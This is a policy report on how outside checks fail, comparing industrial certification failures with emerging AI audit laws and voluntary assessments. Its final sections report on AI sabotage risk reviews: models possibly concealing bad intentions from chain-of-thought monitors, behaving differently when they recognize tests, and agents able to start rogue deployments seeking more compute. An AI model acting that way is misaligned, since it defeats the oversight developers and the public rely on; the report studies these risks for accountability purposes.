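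The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, under a deal that postponed its prosecution for deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The two sides then reached a new agreement, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. A jury acquitted the only individual to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

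### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. European law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to approve the company's quality system. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland for this.

TÜV Rheinland checked whether PIP had suitable procedures for making implants, but didn't test the implants. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice, the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined business records or ordered tests of the product. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported that the implants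 were rupturing unusually often.

PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud much earlier. The company bought far too little medical gel from its only authorized supplier to fill the implants it made. A French appeals court called the discrepancy "obvious", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). An auditor could have compared the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made without a chemist or a surprise visit, though PIP might have forged its records if it had expected anyone to ask for them.

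French courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. A court first ordered it to pay damages, but in 2015 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018. It held that a certifier has a duty of vigilance and must take every necessary measure, including surprise visits, when it has evidence of a problem (Jersey Evening Post). In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court became the first appeals court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). It awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, or about €39 million in total.

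TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that appeals courts reached very different conclusions in 2021 and that some claimants lost. The Cour de cassation returned to the question of certifiers' liability in January and June 2024. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the court held a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

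Under the vigilance rule, which the EU court set out in 2017, notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must act on signs that a product may not comply. At PIP, the clearest signs were in the business records. This shows a gap in the rule, because an auditor that has to look harder only after seeing a warning can stay ignorant by not looking where warnings are likely to be. Later EU rules address this more directly by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test product samples.

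TÜV Rheinland argues that the courts have blamed it unfairly for PIP's wrongdoing. Its argument has some force, because PIP deliberately deceived it, and a court convicted the manufacturer of fraud. PIP had also gone bankrupt, and Courthouse News reports that the women turned to the certifier because PIP couldn't pay. The lawsuits partly reflect who still had money, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much each company contributed to the harm.

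### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 by the families' count, which includes two unborn babies. Many of the dead were in a canteen and offices that Vale, the mine's owner, had kept directly below the dam. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD (a separate company from TÜV Rheinland) had declared the dam stable.

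Vale hired and paid the subsidiary, whose engineers knew that the dam had problems. They reported faulty drainage in March 2018, but Vale largely ignored their recommendations, according to *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns on corporate abuses. The engineers also calculated a stability factor of 1.09, below the usual benchmark of 1.3. This factor is roughly the strength of a dam divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. The Centre says that the engineers then switched to faulty calculation methods and signed the declaration anyway.

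An email from May 2018 suggests why. One of the subsidiary's engineers wrote that the dam would probably fail the assessment, and that Vale would, as always, corner the firm and ask whether it would sign. Brazilian prosecutors also say that Vale replaced another engineering firm, Tractebel, after it refused to sign a declaration for the dam. If so, TÜV SÜD's engineers had recent reason to think their firm could also be replaced if it refused.

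Evidence that auditors favor paying clients usually comes from patterns across many audits, but here an engineer described the pressure in writing before the disaster. His email doesn't prove that the pressure caused the signature, because engineers can honestly disagree about how to model wet mining waste. The courts still have to decide whether the new method was a defensible choice or an excuse.

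Seven years later, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD's staff committed a crime. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) reports that a trial of employees of both companies opened in February 2026. The hearings involve 17 defendants and will continue into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

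About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a press release from the claimants' law firm, describes hearings in May 2026 as progress, but the court still has to hear technical experts and witnesses. TÜV SÜD denies liability. One of its lawyers argued in 2021 that the operator is responsible for a dam's stability, according to Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*, and Vale, the operator, had by then agreed to pay €6 billion in damages. Vale was clearly responsible for the dam, but if that fully excused the certifier, nobody would have much reason to rely on the certifier's declaration.

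### The Ali Enterprises factory

A fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers on September 11, 2012. Many couldn't get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. Three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA, working through a local subcontractor, had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A factory that wants this certificate normally hires and pays the certifier.

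Survivors' groups and their allies complained to the Italian office that hears disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should have noticed child labor, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and should have demanded changes before granting the certificate.

RINA denies that it contributed to the fire. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *RINA's response to European Center for Constitutional & Human Rights call*, it said that a certifier can't verify how a factory applies its safety system from day to day, and that the company and local authorities are responsible for enforcing safety rules. That fairly describes what a short audit can do, but buyers saw a certificate that the factory met a safety standard. If RINA is right about the limits of its work, the certificate gave buyers more assurance than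 any certifier could justify.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how the audit failed. Campaigners say in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clean Clothes Campaign writes open letter to RINA* that RINA refused to show them its audit reports. The auditors may have missed the locked exits, seen them and passed the factory anyway, or come on a day when managers had unlocked them. Each of these failures would need a different remedy.

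The factory's owners could have unlocked the doors, and Pakistani inspectors could have enforced the law. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, could have made safe exits a condition of its orders. A Karachi court found in 2020 that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but workers need open exits however a fire starts.

RINA seems to have faced no legal penalty. Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the complainants, reports in *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* that after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that included payments to the families. KiK did pay compensation. The Italy National Contact Point (2020) closed the case that December with a final statement and recommendations, which it cannot enforce.

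### Repairs under the Bangladesh Accord

The collapse of Rana Plaza, a building of clothing factories near Dhaka, killed more than 1,100 people in April 2013. TÜV Rheinland had audited one of its factories against a social standard the year before, but such audits didn't cover structural safety. Within weeks of the collapse, international brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which changed nearly every feature of the usual factory audit.

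Brands in the Accord paid for inspections according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, so the engineers didn't depend on factory owners for work. Unions and brands governed the Accord jointly. Engineers examined buildings, wiring and fire exits, and the Accord published their reports along with each factory's repair plan and progress. A factory had to make the repairs, and its customers had to help make them affordable. If it refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. Unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking the agreement.

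The trade publication Just Style reports that 97 percent of the factories lacked safe escape routes when engineers first inspected them. By May 2017 the program covered 1,524 inspected factories and had cut off orders to another 71, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017* (2017). A further 207 had closed, about half of them to relocate. The threat of losing orders was therefore credible, although the Accord carried it out against only about one factory for every 21 that remained.

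Later that year, 80 percent of repairs were complete, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. Only 120 of more than 1,600 factories had fixed everything from their first inspection, but 94.8 percent had dealt with lockable exits, one of the deadliest problems and one of the cheapest to fix.

A separate body in Bangladesh, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners run it together. The Daily Star notes that the original Accord could legally make brands stop buying from a factory that neglected repairs, but the council can't. The brands remain bound by a successor agreement with the unions, and 184 had signed its Bangladesh program by June 2024, according to the International Accord (2024).

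The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives totals for 1,773 factories as of June 30, 2026.

| Fire, electrical and structural hazards | Number found | Inspectors confirmed the repair | Including repairs that factories report but inspectors haven't confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first inspections | 95,912 | 81% | 87% |
| At later inspections | 60,413 | 81% | 89% |
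| All | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |

About 30,000 hazards still have no confirmed repair. The overall rate is almost the same as in 2017, but this doesn't mean that repairs stopped, because inspectors kept finding new hazards, the list of factories changed, and the council revised its method of calculation in 2026. A missing sign and a cracked column also count equally in the percentages, so a factory could reach 90 percent and still be dangerous.

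The Accord's original scope left out boiler inspections, and in 2017 a boiler explosion at a factory in the program killed more than ten people. Inspectors have since found critical defects in 641 boilers. About half now have confirmed repairs, and the rest are out of use temporarily or permanently. Factories report having fixed 73 percent of boiler hazards of all kinds, but inspectors have confirmed repairs for only 13 percent, largely because routine follow-up visits began only in June 2025.

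No study appears to have isolated the Accord's effect on deaths or injuries. After Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi government started its own inspections, a group of mostly North American brands ran a parallel program, and publicity put pressure on the whole industry. Factories supplying Accord brands were probably larger and richer than others, so selection effects would bias a comparison of accident rates. The repair figures come from the inspection program itself, and there seem to be no published repeat inspections to verify them.

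Even so, more than 120,000 confirmed repairs would be hard to explain without giving the Accord some of the credit. Many of the repaired hazards had been there for years, and some factories had passed social audits without fixing them. The number of lives saved is much less certain, because repairs such as fire doors protect workers only when there is a fire.

### Four ways a check can fail

The failures fall into four groups. In the first, a conflict of interest gives the checker a reason not to report a problem. In the second, the scope is so narrow that even an honest checker isn't asked to look at the thing that goes wrong. In the third, the checker looks for the right thing but doesn't have enough access to see it. In the fourth, someone finds a problem, but nobody with the power to fix it does so.

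| Case | Conflict of interest | Narrow scope | Poor access | No consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing employed the FAA's representatives | They didn't always have to report safety concerns | The FAA didn't see key test results or know about the redesign | Boeing left known concerns unresolved, and the FAA let the plane fly after the first crash |
| PIP | PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland | Auditors checked procedures and didn't test implants | Staff hid the silicone before announced visits | Not the main problem, since few people outside PIP knew |
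| Brumadinho | Vale paid the subsidiary and, according to prosecutors, had replaced a stricter firm | No, engineers examined the dam's stability | No, they had the data they needed | Vale largely ignored the drainage warnings |
| Ali Enterprises | Likely, if the factory paid as usual | By RINA's account, certifiers can't verify daily practice | Unknown without the audit report | Neither the authorities nor customers had made the factory safe |

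Most of the cases fit several groups, so it helps to ask which single change would have helped most in each. At Brumadinho, that change would probably have been an engineer whom Vale couldn't replace. At PIP, testing an implant or comparing gel purchases with production would have helped more than assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, because an independent auditor with the same checklist and advance notice could easily have missed the fraud too.

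In the MAX case, the FAA most needed information that Boeing already had. A rule requiring representatives to report every serious safety concern directly to the agency might have prevented both crashes, but only if the representatives felt safe enough to follow it and the FAA was willing to delay the plane. For Ali Enterprises, the right remedy depends on what the auditors saw, so the first step would have been to publish their report, as the Accord later did for factories in Bangladesh.

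## What laws and agreements require of AI developers

American AI developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, and each company could decide whether to follow its own. Three states now legally require developers to publish them, and Illinois will also require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their frameworks. European rules put more weight on outside tests of the models themselves.

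### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing their risk assessments.

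New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires the same frameworks and reports as California law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Both laws require a transparency report to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The reports are therefore still self-attestations, although a developer that lies in one now risks a fine. In the compliance condition p × d × F ≥ c, the laws introduced a penalty (F) but did little to raise the chance of a check (p) or of detection (d). An attorney general would probably learn of a false report only from an employee, a leak or an accident.

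As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators later dropped the audits, but it is unclear exactly when. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still listed them among the requirements of the bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul.

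Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed a replacement that is closer to California's law and does not require audits. California's law doesn't require them either, although the state's AI policy working group had recommended them. Another bill in the New York State Senate would require developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they follow their frameworks.

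### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement applies only to companies that meet both of two conditions: they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

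The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require large developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. They must then hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

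The audit covers one section of the Act, which includes the duties to publish a framework, follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements about risk. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because both are outside that section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as a check on the Act's obligations in general.

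Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. If a model scored 65 percent and the company released it anyway, the auditor could find the score and the release date in the company's records. The audit report would have to describe and explain this deviation. If the developer had set the limit at 90 percent, the same release would comply.

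The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. Responsible Care's certifiers were similarly limited because they checked chemical companies' management systems instead of their emissions.

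The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. This could reveal problems even at a company that follows its framework exactly. For example, a safety team that can't delay a release is a weakness even if no one has overruled it yet.

### Who hires the auditor and what the public sees

The developer hires and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The report has to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

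These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. In the honesty condition q × L ≥ R, R is the value of keeping the client, which could be large because very few companies need this kind of audit. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep a client, and it doesn't require backchecks or penalize an auditor who files a false report. Even Gujarat's old system of pollution audits had such a time limit and let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors.

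Illinois does require publication. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An auditor whose name is on a published report has more reputation to lose if an accident later shows that the report was wrong.

However, the developer makes the redactions. It may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general and the agency can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. The agency must review reports of serious incidents, but it has no explicit duty to review the other reports it receives.

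The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so auditors may have to negotiate for both. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are a reasonable protection against theft, but they make the auditor's work harder to recheck.

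### Penalties in Illinois

Only the attorney general can sue for violations of these duties. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that would need an audit, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

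If the framework requires a delay that would cost a company $20 million, the company has little reason to wait, even if it is certain to be fined $1 million. Similarly, if an audit cost $2 million, a company would save at least $1 million by skipping its first one, even after a $1 million fine, but a $3 million penalty for skipping the second would exceed the cost of the audit.

Bad publicity may matter more than the fines. A report that a developer released a model against its own rules could drive away customers. The Act gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it leaves existing legal remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence case and cite the audit. These risks give a developer a reason to follow its framework, but also to redact heavily and look for an auditor who will word criticism mildly.

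### California's voluntary verifiers and registered auditors

California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first creates a category of "independent verification organizations", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set procedures for suspending these organizations and criteria for choosing them, including technical expertise and independence. Designated organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result.

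*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an assessment organization or undergo an audit. The organizations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any developer. If only careful developers volunteer, the assessments will look more effective than they are.

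An early draft of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to volunteer. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. But a certificate from a lenient certifier would have given the same protection as one from a strict certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but isn't conclusive.

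The second law regulates auditors whether or not they seek this designation. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law must join a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work. It also excludes anyone who held an important role at the company in the past year in the matters under audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months.

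Registration is much weaker than accreditation. An auditor has to describe its services, procedures and qualifications but doesn't have to pass a test of competence, and the registry must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse any auditor. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, which gives auditors more to lose (L). The state will depend heavily on tips to find auditors who break the rules, because audit reports go to the company and no one is legally required to publish them. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct.

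The requirements for the report's contents are stricter. The report must state what the auditor didn't assess and any serious gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. If Illinois's auditors did the same, readers could tell a thorough audit from one in which the auditor saw only written policies.

### Objections to audit laws

Opponents argue that states are requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, she expected a registry without such standards to lead to uneven audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered AI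 auditors could provide the same kind of confidence.

The comparison with finance is only partly convincing, because financial auditors measure profits and debts under detailed rules that took decades to develop. Illinois requires AI audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An auditor can use such standards to decide how to sample records or document evidence, but not to decide how many tests are enough to show that a model can't help a terrorist. The objection is therefore stronger against audits of whether a model is safe than against checks on whether a company ran the tests it promised, which make up most of what Illinois requires.

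California must publish criteria for designated verifiers a year before registration becomes compulsory, which addresses some of the criticism. This doesn't help Illinois much, because Illinois's audit requirement begins on the date California's criteria are due.

Other objections concern cost and delay. Opponents of the early RAISE bill argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that requirements such as annual audits would slow innovation and fall hardest on new developers. Illinois avoids much of the cost and delay by exempting companies with $500 million or less in revenue and by not requiring an auditor's approval before a release. Some industry groups still opposed its audit requirement, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

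Registering auditors also costs states money. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered, each would have to pay $100,000 a year to cover even the lower figure. Such a fee might discourage universities and small nonprofits, which are among the groups least dependent on AI developers for income.

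Supporters reply that waiting for an accident would be worse. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". That is a good argument for some outside check, but it doesn't show that this kind of audit would prevent a catastrophe.

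### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

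Signatories agree to test their own models and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. An outside evaluator might question a model about making a pathogen and judge the danger directly, whereas an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own rules for such testing.

Under the Code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. The second is when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

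The first exception saves work on minor updates, but the developer makes the initial judgment that a model is similar enough. The second is understandable in a field with few experts, but it weakens the developer's incentive to help that field grow, because a shortage of evaluators excuses the developer from using them.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do so when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts, who don't depend on the developer for future assignments because the Commission appoints them.

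The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its recall. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, roughly a hundred times Illinois's highest penalty for a single violation. The Commission may evaluate models but has no required schedule, so the chance of a check (p) depends on its priorities and staff.

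### The White House Accord and federal pre-emption

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

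State law may indirectly give the pledge some force. From 2027, Illinois will prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed an outside auditor had approved its controls could break that law, even though breaking the accord carries no penalty.

Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement with a federal law.

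All three states let developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of some or all of the state's rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A federal law that required only disclosure therefore wouldn't replace Illinois's rules unless Congress also overrode them. The accord seems unlikely to qualify as a substitute either, because it doesn't legally require an audit.

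### How the regimes compare

The table applies the five features from the start of the report to each set of rules.

| Regime | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who learns the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | No outside checker required | Not applicable | Not applicable | The public reads the developer's own account | Fines for false statements or missing documents |
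| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer; the state and public get a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; publicity |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | What the developer agrees to | The developer | No penalty for a poor audit result alone; the state can remove a bad auditor |
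| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with exceptions | Usually the developer | The model and information needed to test it | The developer and the Commission | Possible enforcement under the AI Act |
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The model, including source code | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of revenue or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| White House Accord | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule | No legal penalty |

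Only the Commission's own evaluations prevent the developer from choosing who checks it, but the Commission doesn't have to carry them out on any schedule. Illinois requires an audit every year but lets the developer pick the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system.

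## What outside assessments of AI developers have done and found

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of AI software that scores or ranks job applicants, and researchers have checked how many employers comply. Outside assessments of frontier AI developers have so far been voluntary, and Illinois's first audits of these developers are more than a year away.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

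An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool favors applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

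*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked for these postings at 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. An employer may post nothing because it has no tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, the audit requirement still depends on self-attestation at the first step.

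In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the department's chance of detecting a violation (d) was about 6 percent. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

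Illinois avoids part of this problem by using computing power and revenue to define who needs an audit, since these are harder to dispute than how much a tool influences a manager. But someone still has to notice when an audit is missing or worthless.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes against its developer's wishes that help cause a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or with the training data of its successors. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the argument and publish its opinion.

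METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR reviewed Anthropic's report. From August 20, a small METR team had access to the unredacted draft, a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from its tests. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in calls. METR published its review on October 28, after the report and the review had each gone through several revisions.

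METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. Several concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of the text while still having them.

Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate further, find evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. Anthropic's first reply seems to have been an honest mistake, and the correction is probably the best evidence in the case that outside review can improve a self-attestation.

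METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier issues. One remaining concern was that Opus 4 might recognize tests and behave differently in them, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory, without revealing this in anything it wrote.

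METR couldn't verify some of what Anthropic told it, including estimates of how much more computation Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to look for contradictions. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, but this is weak reassurance. If one relevant employee in ten knew of a false answer, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have at most a 10 percent chance of exposing it.

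Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction accurately, and it judged the redactions reasonable. Readers of an Illinois audit may have to rely on the developer's own assurance that redactions are accurately marked and reasonable.

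### Later reviews and a critical verdict

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026 it published reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and explained how its opinions of them differed (METR, 2026). This let readers see what had changed between versions, which is unusual in private auditing.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report about AI systems automating AI research, and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how the model was used. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the overall argument overlooked ways AI could speed up research substantially.

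METR evidently can publish an unfavorable opinion of a company that gives it access. Even an unpaid assessor has something to lose by being strict. In the honesty condition q × L ≥ R, R can be the value of being invited back rather than a fee, since an organization that studies unreleased models has little to study without an invitation. Five months after the critical review, Anthropic gave METR broader access than any other assessor, so the review evidently didn't end the relationship. But one case can't show how companies generally treat their critics.

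The May review also went out of date quickly. In an updated version, METR notes that the review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A boiler inspector's report stays useful for months because the boiler stays roughly the same, but an AI developer may be using a much more capable model by the time reviewers finish reviewing the previous one.

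Publication terms have varied between developers. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without some of the usual restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR disclosed this at the top, so readers could discount the post, but they couldn't tell whether the approval process had changed anything. Lawyers may have good reasons to check for trade secrets. The case for having a communications team approve an independent finding seems weaker, because its job includes protecting the company's image.

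### One assessment at four companies

METR carried out its broadest assessment between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' intentions. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.) Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

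According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which an agent pursues its own goals, such as getting more computing power. However, the agents were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

METR has also placed testers inside two of the companies to examine their internal monitoring. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and another spent three weeks at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, also a nonprofit. Both exercises revealed weaknesses in the companies' internal safeguards.

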